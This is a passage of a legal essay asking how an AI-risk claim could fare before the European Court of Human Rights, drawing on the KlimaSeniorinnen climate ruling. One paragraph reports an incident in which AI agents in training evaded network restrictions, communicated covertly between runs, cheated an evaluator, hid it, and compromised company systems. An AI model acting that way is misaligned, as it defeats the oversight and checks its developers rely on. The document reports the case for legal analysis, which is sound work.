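Until a serious accident happens, an applicant would have to prove the danger from AI with expert evidence, as the Polynesians and the neighbours of the Swiss nuclear plants tried to do. The women in KlimaSeniorinnen also relied partly on forecasts, but they had a great advantage because no government in the case disputed the science.

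### How the Court settled the climate facts

The European Court of Human Rights began with its usual standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt". This is less strict than it sounds, because an applicant can meet it with strong, clear and consistent inferences or with a presumption that nobody rebuts (paragraph 427). The Court also considers which right is at stake and how hard the evidence is to get.

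The Court is flexible when only the government has the relevant information, but this would be of limited help to an AI applicant because companies hold most of the information about frontier models. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A government could therefore truthfully answer that it had nothing to disclose. The applicant's best reply would be to cite the Italian waste judgment, in which the Court did not let a state benefit from its own failure to investigate.

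In paragraph 429, the Court explained why it trusted the IPCC. Governments set the body up, but independent experts do the work, following rigorous procedures for choosing literature, reviewing and approving reports, and correcting errors after publication. The approval stage matters most for the comparison with AI, because governments go through each summary for policymakers line by line before publication, and a government that has accepted a sentence this way can hardly tell a judge that it is wrong.

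The Court noted in paragraphs 432 and 433 that neither Switzerland nor any intervening state had challenged the IPCC's findings. The findings matched what states had accepted in climate treaties. Switzerland had based its policy on them, and its environment office regularly warned the public about the effects of climate change. The judges therefore did not have to choose between rival experts.

In paragraph 436 the Court took it as a matter of fact that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" of five things:

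- human-caused climate change exists;
- it seriously threatens Convention rights, now and in the future;
- states know this and can take effective measures against it;
- the risks are projected to be lower if warming stays within 1.5°C and states act urgently;
- current global efforts are not enough to stay within that limit.

"Sufficiently reliable indications" is a lower standard than certainty, so an AI applicant would not have to prove that a catastrophe will happen. But she would need good evidence on each of the five points, or an argument that the court should not require the points she cannot support.

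### Two scientific bodies

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the science on AI risk. The result was the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February 2026 with help from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominators included the European Union and ten Convention states, Switzerland among them, but not the United States. Nominees can be working scientists. Australia's, for example, was a research director at its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text, which does not necessarily represent the views of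 the governments that supported it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three-year terms, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The members serve as individuals and may not cover military AI, so their work would not support a claim about autonomous weapons. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

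The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

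Their wording is cautious, though, and a government would quote it. The UN Panel lists biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It found that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to make a bioengineered agent, but that scientists still don't understand well how large the risk is.

The main difference from the IPCC is that governments approve neither report. The UN Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This freedom may well produce better science, but it makes the findings less useful against a government in court. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political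 legitimacy, and cites climate change as a case where the balance has worked. The General Assembly's vote on who would write the reports gives the Panel some legitimacy, but governments did not vote on what the reports would contain.

A government's lawyer would also notice how much the two groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites that report for several conclusions, including that existing AI governance is insufficient. The UN findings are therefore a less independent confirmation than they appear.

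The Court could still use the AI reports. It relies on studies by relevant international bodies in ordinary environmental cases, and it could accept these reports if nobody disputed them. But a government would have far more room to dispute them than Switzerland had to dispute the IPCC's findings.

### The five findings applied to AI

**The danger exists.** Scientists can measure the planet's warming. For AI, an applicant would first have to define the danger, and "AI" alone is too vague. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people use it for everything from chess programs to systems that predict protein shapes. An applicant could avoid this objection with a narrower claim, for example that general-purpose models acting with little supervision sometimes break out of their developers' restrictions.

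The evidence for that claim is strong. The incident the California plaintiffs cite took place between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

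Experts disagree about what the incident means. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model, and they find the Panel's structure opaque. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already criticised the Panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train it. If the critics are right, an applicant would find it harder to argue that AI is slipping out of human control but easier to argue that her government should supervise developers, and a Convention claim needs only the second argument. The Panel itself said the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more concerned that the agents appeared to have adopted their own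 goals.

**It seriously threatens rights.** AI already harms people in ways that engage the Convention. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced what vulnerable users already believed, and a rapid spread of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. An applicant could prove these harms to almost any standard, but they would do little to prove a risk of catastrophe. In the climate case, present harm was evidence of future harm, because heatwaves kill people now for the same reason they will kill more people later. But when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, a judge learns almost nothing about whether another model will help someone build a pathogen.

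The link between present evidence and future harm is stronger for cyberattacks. The Panel reports that within a few weeks of testing in 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. An attacker with that ability could plausibly disable hospitals or power grids. The evidence for the worst outcomes, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control, is much weaker. It consists of warning signs and a fairly widespread view among experts that such outcomes are possible.

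**States know and can act.** A government that nominated someone to advise on the Safety Report could hardly deny knowing about the danger. Whether it could act effectively is less certain. The Panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, and that there is little evidence on whether existing governance measures work. Nobody in the Swiss case doubted that burning less fossil fuel reduces emissions. A shortage of staff would be a poor defence, since a government can hire people. A stronger defence would be that nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable system under control.

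**The risk is lower below a stated limit.** The AI evidence is weakest on this point. The IPCC compares the harm it expects at 1.5°C with the harm it expects at higher temperatures, but no scientific body has published an equivalent comparison for AI. Some developers restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the Panel points out that the developers define these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. An expert witness could say that more safety testing would probably help, but not how much danger would remain.

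**Present efforts fall short.** Experts agree fairly broadly on this. The Panel calls existing governance fragmented, concentrated at company level and insufficient. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and find that most efforts to manage the risk remain voluntary. Some critics of the Panel would agree that companies face too little scrutiny, though they reject its account of the cause. But the Court could measure climate efforts against a limit. AI has no such limit, so an applicant can show that oversight is thin but not how far it falls short of what would prevent a catastrophe.

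### Disagreement about probability

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe may still disagree widely about how likely it is. The UN Panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. A government would reply that the same is true of many technologies, and that the lack of a guarantee does not establish a threat.

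Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the best-known attempt to quantify expert opinion. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. One group was asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and its median answer was 5%. Another group was asked only about such catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

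A judge might well find a 5% chance of extinction alarming. The survey is decent evidence that the worry is common among researchers, but poor evidence of the actual probability. The second question covers only some of the catastrophes covered by the first, so the answer to it should have been lower, but it was twice as high. This suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions instead of worked-out estimates. The survey also predates the agents and incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction. The IPCC's projections, by contrast, rest on physical measurements and models that other scientists can check.

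A government could also call serious dissenters as witnesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and they reject the view that superintelligence will remove that limit. All three worked on the Safety Report, Kapoor and Bommasani as writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so a court could not dismiss them as outsiders.

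Their position would help a government less than it might hope. They call advanced AI transformative, want serious reform of institutions, and favour a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected part at present. In cross-examination, they would probably weaken a claim that the state must slow AI development, but they might strengthen a claim that it has done too little to prepare, for example by leaving hospitals exposed to AI-assisted attacks.

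### What governments have conceded

The strongest admission, and one of the oldest, is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The signatories included the ten Convention states that later nominated advisers to the Safety Report. The declaration creates no legal duties, but an applicant could use it as evidence of what a government knew.

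A signatory could not plausibly claim that it was unaware of the danger, but it could correctly say that it had accepted only a possibility. In the Swiss case, governments had repeatedly agreed over decades that climate change was happening and required urgent action. A signatory that agreed to a single sentence about potential harm, written when AI was much less capable, conceded far less.

Later statements do not seem to have built on it in the way that successive climate agreements built on one another. The 2023 meeting was called an AI Safety Summit, but the 2026 meeting, in India, was called an AI Impact Summit. In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, calls the report an essential tool and mentions trust, prosperity and growth, but no particular danger. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was franker, and called global risk management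 "still immature", with significant gaps in the evidence. His words would not count as an admission by a respondent state, however, because India is not a party to the Convention. The same is true of anything American and Chinese leaders said in their talks on AI in autumn 2026.

European governments have also accepted the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement in which states committed to identify and mitigate the risks of emerging technologies and to ensure human oversight. The agreement is useful background, but its language is so general that a government could say it already complies.

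An applicant would do better to cite what the respondent state's own agencies have written. Switzerland's past admission that its 2020 target was inadequate counted against it, and a national AI agency's test results or an official risk assessment might count against a state in the same way. The United Kingdom would be in an especially awkward position as a respondent, because its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the Safety Report. The Austrian association imagined earlier would have less to quote, because Austria did not sign the Bletchley Declaration in its own name or nominate an adviser to the report, although the EU did both. The Austrian member of the UN Panel, Johanna Pirker, does not represent her government.

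National judges could also establish the facts. Under paragraph 430 of KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights attaches particular importance to national courts' findings and departs from them only when the circumstances make this unavoidable. If an Austrian court heard experts from both sides and found that AI posed a serious danger, the Strasbourg judges could start from that finding even if the government still disagreed. The same rule would hurt the applicant if the national court found the danger speculative. She should therefore present her full scientific case, including her best experts, to the national court.

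### Whether a credible warning is enough

An applicant could argue that she needs far less scientific agreement than there was behind the climate judgment. Paragraph 438 of that judgment requires evidence of a risk that meets "a certain threshold", and under paragraph 435 Article 8 can apply to a sufficiently severe risk before any harm occurs. Neither paragraph mentions scientific consensus. In other cases, one expert report on the Istanbul rubbish tip and early, inconclusive studies of cancer in Campania were enough to require the authorities to act, and the Court also cited precaution in the Romanian cyanide case.

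Both scientific groups also describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for conclusive evidence may get it too late to act on it. A court that demanded consensus before it recognised any duty would make this problem worse. But Bengio and colleagues add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. A judge could accept that the dilemma exists and still conclude that elected politicians should decide how to handle it.

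The French nuclear tests case is the harder precedent for her, because experts there disagreed about whether the atoll could break apart. In the cases about the rubbish tip and the cyanide plant, nobody seriously disputed how the harm could happen.

The reply passes this test for some AI dangers but not for others. Agents have already broken out of their restrictions, and models have found serious flaws in widely used software. People can see how either could cause harm without accepting a theory about superintelligence. A government that made no attempt to investigate these dangers would be in a position similar to Italy's. Human extinction is much closer to the fracture of the atoll, because experts still dispute several of the steps that would lead to extinction.

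If the warning is credible enough to create a duty, the applicant could reasonably ask judges to require that her government assess the danger, monitor it and take some precautions. But the government would still have wide discretion over which precautions to take and how much risk to accept, because there is no consensus on AI risk like the one that helped to narrow states' discretion over climate targets.

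## Whether harm from AI can be traced to a state's inaction

An applicant who convinces the judges that AI is dangerous still has to connect the danger to something her own government failed to do. The Swiss women faced the same difficulty, because the emissions behind their heatwaves came from all over the world. In earlier environmental cases the Court had rarely discussed causation separately. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights gave it several sections and, in paragraph 425, distinguished four links:

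- from greenhouse gas emissions to climate change;
- from climate change to effects on human rights, now and in the future;
- from a state's acts or omissions to harm, or a risk of harm, to particular people;
- from one state's conduct to harm that many states have helped to cause.

### How the Court handled each link

The Court treated the link between emissions and climate change as a scientific question, which the IPCC had answered. Stoyanova thinks science played a smaller part than this suggests. The Court also relies on national laws, international standards and the findings of national authorities, and it usually accepts the causal assumptions behind them without examining the evidence. This could help an applicant in a case about AI. The EU's AI Act already assumes that the most capable models can create serious risks, and a government that applies the Act would struggle to deny this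 before the Court.

The Court treated whether climate change affects rights as a legal question about what the rights cover, and it accepted a sufficiently severe risk as enough. Stoyanova observes that "severe" could mean that the harm is likely, that it would be very bad, or some mixture of the two. The choice of meaning hardly mattered in the Swiss case, since heatwaves are both frequent and deadly. It could decide an AI case, because extinction is as bad as harm can get but experts disagree about how likely it is.

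In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court refused to apply a strict but-for test to the link between a state and particular people. Stoyanova points out that the Court had never applied such a test to a state's failure to protect people, and had expressly rejected it in 2002. The refusal was therefore not a concession to climate applicants, and an AI applicant would not need a climate exception to avoid the test.

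The Court then addressed the objection that Switzerland produces only a small part of the world's emissions. It first cited the UN's climate convention, under which states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" and each must do its share according to its own capabilities, whatever the others do. The Court added that this fits its ordinary law, in which several states can each be responsible for their own part in a violation. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece*, for example, the Court held Greece responsible for the conditions in which it detained an Afghan asylum seeker, and Belgium responsible for sending him to Greece.

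Finally, the Court addressed what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument, that a single country can do little about the global climate. It held that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", even without proof that the measures would have worked.

### Where the real-prospect test comes from

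The Court cited this test from *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), a case about sexual abuse in a school. In 1973 the principal of an Irish primary school sexually assaulted a nine-year-old pupil about 20 times. The state paid for the school and set its curriculum, but the Catholic Church ran it. Someone had complained about him to the school's manager in 1971, but the manager told no state authority. The judgment records more than 400 incidents of abuse by him from the mid-1960s onwards, but no complaint reached the state until 1995.

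The European Court of Human Rights held Ireland responsible even though it accepted that the state could not have known about this particular teacher. The state knew from its own prosecutions that sexual crime against children was common, and it had handed most primary schools to a private body without any effective way of detecting and reporting abuse. The judges thought proper action on the 1971 complaint could reasonably have been expected to prevent the abuse two years later.

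Much of this would help an applicant in an AI case. A government that leaves safety testing to developers and does not require them to report what they find is in a similar position to Ireland's. If it knew that models of a certain kind were dangerous, it could not avoid responsibility by saying that it had never heard of the particular model that caused the harm. It also could not avoid responsibility by saying that safety was the company's job.

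The weakness of the comparison is that Ireland controlled the remedy. If it had required schools to report abuse, no other country could have cancelled the effect. Stoyanova notes that the Court's earlier uses of the test involved no such complication. In Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Question(s) of Causation* (2024), she argues that the test is whether a specific measure would probably have helped, and that it has nothing to do with how states share responsibility. She observes that the Court never mentioned the test after paragraph 444. The Court found Swiss law inadequate without asking what difference a better law would have made to anyone.

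An applicant in an AI case could argue from this that a gap in the law is enough. Her government would have the better answer, which is that the Court could skip the test in 2024 because the climate treaties had already connected each country's emissions cuts to a common result. In paragraph 444, the Court says that the test should be understood in the light of the UN climate convention, which tells states to anticipate, prevent or minimise the causes of climate change. Without such a treaty for AI, judges would probably want to know which measure the applicant has in mind and what it would achieve.

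### A sudden disaster

How hard it is to trace harm from AI to a state's inaction depends on how the harm happens. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the "decisive" route, very advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse. The distinction is also useful for less severe disasters.

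Suppose a small group uses a model to design a pathogen, and the outbreak kills 3,000 people in Austria. The police might recover the group's conversations with the model and see which steps it supplied. A government lawyer would say that the group could have found the same information in textbooks, so experts would have to compare what people can do with and without the model. If AI agents had shut down a power grid on their own, the developer's records might be enough to prove it, provided the developer had kept them and handed them over.

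The effect on rights would be obvious, since people had died, and their families could show that the harm affected them personally. The families would then have to show that Austria had failed to act, which they could do without blaming it for the model's existence. For example, Austria might have failed to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, even though its own experts had recommended this. If the group had bought its material from such a company, the checks would have had a real prospect of preventing the outbreak. The experts' recommendation would resemble the 1971 complaint in the Irish case.

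Tracing harm to a state's inaction is much easier after the event. Beforehand, there are no conversations to recover, and the applicant must predict which model, weapon and missing safeguard would matter. But she could complain that nobody checks DNA orders without saying who will place the fatal order, because the Irish judgment required a system for reporting abuse in general.

### Harm that builds up

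Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Even if none of these developments is catastrophic alone, they aggravate one another and leave society too fragile to absorb the next shock.

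Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total does serious and perhaps irreversible damage. The legal resemblance is just as close, because the harm has countless sources in ordinary business and government, and no single decision explains it. The Court's reasoning that a state makes a risk worse by failing to reduce it would fit this scenario well. Its treatment of each state's share of responsibility would also fit, since every country has banks, employers and public offices that use AI, and can regulate them.

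A claimant would find it much harder to trace harm to a state's inaction on AI than to its inaction on climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has practically the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a Swiss boiler or a Chinese power station, so scientists can add emissions together. AI's harms, such as fake videos and automated dismissals, have no common unit. People also lose jobs because of trade and recessions, and they distrust governments for many reasons unconnected with AI. An expert would have to separate AI's contribution from these other causes and then estimate how much of it came from one government's inaction.

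Feedback between the disruptions makes the estimate harder still. The same cyberattack might be a nuisance in a stable country and a disaster in a fragile one, so its effect depends on what else has gone wrong. Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment rather than a forecast and leaves open how much accumulated damage would be critical. That is reasonable in a philosophical paper, but it would leave an applicant in court without anything like the IPCC's account of how emissions lead to heatwaves.

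Another problem is that the Convention contains no general right to a job or to a healthy public debate. It does protect people against unlawful surveillance, and someone whose data the state misused could already bring a case. A lawyer could therefore litigate parts of the scenario separately, under existing law and with real victims. But judges who examine each part separately may never consider the combined danger, just as judges in a case about one car's exhaust would learn little about global warming.

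### What a state without a frontier developer could do

Scientists can calculate the tiny effect of a small country's cut in emissions. By the IPCC's best estimate, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so cutting 10 million tonnes prevents about 0.0000045°C of warming. This adds to whatever other countries achieve. If all 46 Convention states cut their emissions, the world would warm less, even if the United States and China cut nothing.

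A state that hosts a frontier AI developer is in a similar position. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. A government that made its own company completely safe would reduce this to 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. These numbers are invented, and the gain could disappear if less careful rivals hired the company's staff and took over its customers. Climate policy has a similar problem when factories move abroad, although emissions from home heating are unlikely to move in this way.

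A country with no frontier developer has no company to make safer, so its safety rules for developers would leave the figure at 4.9%. The applicant could reply that under paragraph 442 a state's duty depends on its capabilities, and that European states have other powers. But the Court took that principle from the climate treaties, and a power counts under the real-prospect test only if using it would probably help.

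Control over market access is the most familiar of these powers. The EU can keep a model off its market until the developer meets its conditions. A developer that wants European customers might then improve the model for everyone, because maintaining two versions is expensive, or it might sell Europeans a restricted version and change nothing elsewhere. Either way, the conditions do little about a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone can buy it. An individual member state could also argue that EU law leaves it little room to set its own conditions.

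A government could require safety tests or secure containment as a condition of operating data centres where developers train AI models. But a company that disliked the conditions could usually train the same model in another country, which would move the danger without reducing it.

The Netherlands has unusual influence over AI development because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch government controls exports of these machines. Restrictions could slow development elsewhere, including in China, so an applicant in the Netherlands would have a better argument than one in Austria. She would still have to show that slower development would be safer. Existing chips would keep working, and a restriction that held back only one competitor might encourage the others to hurry. The cost to the Netherlands would be large,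 and the Convention does not require states to bear a disproportionate burden. Stoyanova complains that the Court ignored this limit when it ruled against Switzerland, but a government facing such a demand would press the judges to consider it.

The applicant's case is strongest on deployment. Austria can require hospitals to keep working when their computers fail, stop AI agents from controlling a dam without human approval, and prepare for an engineered epidemic. American and Chinese developers cannot undo these measures by continuing to develop AI. The measures also need not prevent an attack, because "mitigating the harm" also satisfies the real-prospect test.

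Measures of this kind resemble adaptation to climate change, which the Court said could not be enough without cuts in emissions. They would do little to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Diplomacy might be a small country's best option against those dangers. An applicant could ask the country to press for an international agreement, but she would struggle to show that this had a real prospect of changing American or Chinese policy. Judges also rarely tell governments how to negotiate.

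Judge Eicke thought the Court should act with "extreme caution" on climate change because an effective response depended on trust and cooperation among all countries, including the United States, China and India. That concern is stronger for AI, because a European country that restricts AI development may achieve nothing unless the leading countries do the same, while one that cuts its emissions helps a little even if cooperation fails.

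### People outside the state's territory

Applicants could instead sue the state where the developer is based, if that state is a party to the Convention. Six young Portuguese applicants tried something similar in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*. According to Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024), they complained of present and future harm from climate change, including heatwaves and wildfires. They thought a case against Portugal alone would achieve little, because most of the emissions came from elsewhere.

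Article 1 of the Convention requires states to secure the rights of everyone "within their jurisdiction". This normally means people on their territory. The main exceptions are people in places abroad that a state effectively controls, usually after military action, and people under the power of its agents, such as prisoners. The applicants proposed a further exception for states that control a person's "Convention interests". Germany, for instance, would have jurisdiction over the applicants because German emissions affected their lives in Portugal.

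The European Court of Human Rights (2024) unanimously decided that the special features it had identified in the Swiss case did not justify new rules on jurisdiction, although it accepted much of the applicants' argument. It agreed that states control the emissions from their territories and that these contribute to harm abroad. It also described climate change as existential for humankind "in a way that sets it apart" from other situations of cause and effect.

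The Court's main reason was that jurisdiction requires control over the person, not just over her interests. Under the applicants' test, almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could bring a case against any Convention state. Since emissions come from basic activities such as transport and farming, governments could not foresee whom they were answerable to. The Court said this would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". It saw no gap in protection, because each state must do its share for people on its own territory, and states can raise one another's responsibilities through the UN.

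One commentator on Verfassungsblog finds the result dismaying at first glance but predictable from the earlier case-law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child take a wider view and would look at whether a state controls the activity that causes the harm. The Strasbourg judges noted this approach but declined to follow it.

The decision is a serious obstacle to AI claims. The existential character of climate change could not extend a state's jurisdiction, so the possibility of an AI catastrophe almost certainly could not either. Suppose a model from a company in Paris disables a hospital in Lisbon and patients die. Their families could bring a complaint against Portugal for leaving the hospital unprotected, but not against France for failing to regulate the company. If the hospital were in Nairobi, the families would ordinarily have no case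 at the European Court of Human Rights.

Applicants suing France over harm from AI could try to distinguish the climate decision. Part of the Court's concern was that emissions come from everybody, whereas France could easily foresee that it might have to answer for a handful of AI developers. The distinction is fair but concerns only the source of the harm. The victims could still be anywhere, and France would have no control over them.

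Their better argument is that the Court's reassurance about gaps in protection does not hold for AI. Portugal has its own emissions to cut, so people there can always hold at least their own government to its share. If Portugal has no frontier developer, its residents can demand better defences from their government, but no government owes them a duty to make frontier models safer. The Court might acknowledge this and still find no jurisdiction, since it treats jurisdiction as a threshold that must be met however serious the danger is.

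Two narrow exceptions might help, though neither would require France to regulate AI developers. The Court has found jurisdiction where state agents killed a particular person abroad, which could cover a government that used an AI weapon to do so. And if French prosecutors opened an investigation into the deaths in Nairobi, the families might be able to complain that it was inadequate.

People who live in France, by contrast, are within its jurisdiction, so an association there could complain that France fails to supervise the company in Paris. If the claim succeeded, it would also make people in Lisbon and Nairobi safer. The claim against France could meet the real-prospect test more easily than one against Portugal, because France can inspect the company and order it to stop.

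## Whether AI has agreed goals and a measurable limit

France could order a company in Paris to stop training a model, but judges who blamed France for not doing so would need some idea of when it should have acted. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights had an agreed goal and a way to measure progress towards it. Governments had agreed by treaty how much warming to allow, and scientists could convert that limit into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

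### Where the Swiss figure comes from

A carbon budget is possible because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of new emissions, and the two effects roughly cancel out. It therefore matters little when or where someone emits a tonne, and countries can convert a temperature goal into a limit on total emissions and divide it among themselves.

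In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC calculated that the world could emit another 400 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 from the start of 2020 and have a 67% chance of staying within the 1.5°C limit. The planet had warmed by about 1.07°C by the 2010s, which left 0.43°C. At the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, emitting 400 Gt would add only about 0.18°C. The rest of the 0.43°C covers other gases such as methane, emissions in the last years before 2020 and an allowance for uncertainty.

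The women's association converted this into a Swiss figure by giving everyone in the world an equal share. The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2020 and Switzerland about 8.6 million:

400 Gt × 8.6 million ÷ 7.8 billion ≈ 0.44 Gt

The 0.44 Gt figure appears in paragraph 569 of KlimaSeniorinnen. The same paragraph gives 0.33 Gt for an 83% chance, which matches the IPCC's smaller world total of 300 Gt. The association estimated that Switzerland would use up the 0.44 Gt by around 2034 even if it cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040.

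Equal shares do not follow from physics, and a method that took account of wealth or past emissions would leave Switzerland with less. The world total is also uncertain. The IPCC warned that it could shift by 220 Gt or more depending on how far countries cut other gases. But these disputes are all about the size or division of a quantity that every government already counts in tonnes.

### How the Court used the missing budget

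The Swiss government defended its lack of a carbon budget by arguing that no established method existed for calculating one and that its existing policy served a similar purpose. The Court was not persuaded, noting that Germany's constitutional court had already rejected the argument that a national budget was impossible to determine and that the EU's climate law provides for indicative budgets. It also doubted that Switzerland's pledges under the Paris Agreement could make up for the missing budget. In paragraph 572 it objected to the absence of any domestic measure "attempting to quantify" the country's remaining carbon budget.

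The Court observed that Switzerland's plans allowed more emissions than even an equal share would, but it did not make 0.44 Gt a legal limit and left the country to work out its own figure. In paragraph 550(a), it also accepted "another equivalent method of quantification" in place of a carbon budget.

An applicant in an AI case would probably rely on that phrase. A government's claim that nobody knows how to measure AI risk would slightly resemble Switzerland's unsuccessful argument, but the comparison is weak because paragraph 550(a) offers a choice between ways of quantifying greenhouse gas emissions. Switzerland already had an inventory of its emissions and was arguing about how to calculate its share of a known total, whereas no such total is known for AI.

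### What the climate treaties contributed

States' accepted commitments to carbon neutrality narrowed their discretion over climate aims. In paragraph 546 the Court also used those commitments, with the IPCC's evidence, to describe each state's duty to help prevent a rise in temperature beyond levels that would seriously and irreversibly harm human rights.

But the Court added in paragraph 547 that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals cannot be the only test of whether a particular country has complied. Each country has to define its own path to carbon neutrality, depending on its emissions and circumstances. If an AI treaty set only a general goal, applicants would therefore still have to show what that goal requires of a particular government.

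### The Framework Convention on AI

The closest equivalent to a climate treaty for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law ("the AI treaty"). The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026).

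The treaty requires its parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies and oversight, and consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. It does not define how much risk is too much. Its central requirement is that AI be consistent with human rights, so a judge using it to determine what human rights require of AI policy would have to return to the European Convention.

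The treaty's exclusions matter for catastrophic risk. The treaty does not cover national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in 2026 did so during training and testing, so an applicant could argue that this exception brings similar tests within the treaty. Most of the work that goes into a new model would still fall outside it.

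The parties can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or address the risks in some other way. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles directly and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the way the treaty covers public and private uses to the setting in which states negotiated it.

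By October 2026, 21 signatories had joined the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. So no European country is bound by it in its own name yet.

Support for the treaty is nevertheless broad. Fifteen of the 46 countries bound by the Convention have signed individually, and the EU's ratification covers the territory of another 27, within the limits of EU powers. Only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have neither signed nor are covered by the EU's ratification. The United States has signed, but China has not.

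An applicant could cite the AI treaty even though it is not in force. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the Court took account of international instruments that Turkey had not ratified. More ratifications would make the treaty better evidence of a European consensus that governments should manage AI risk, but they would not give the Court a measurable limit on risk to enforce.

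### The EU AI Act

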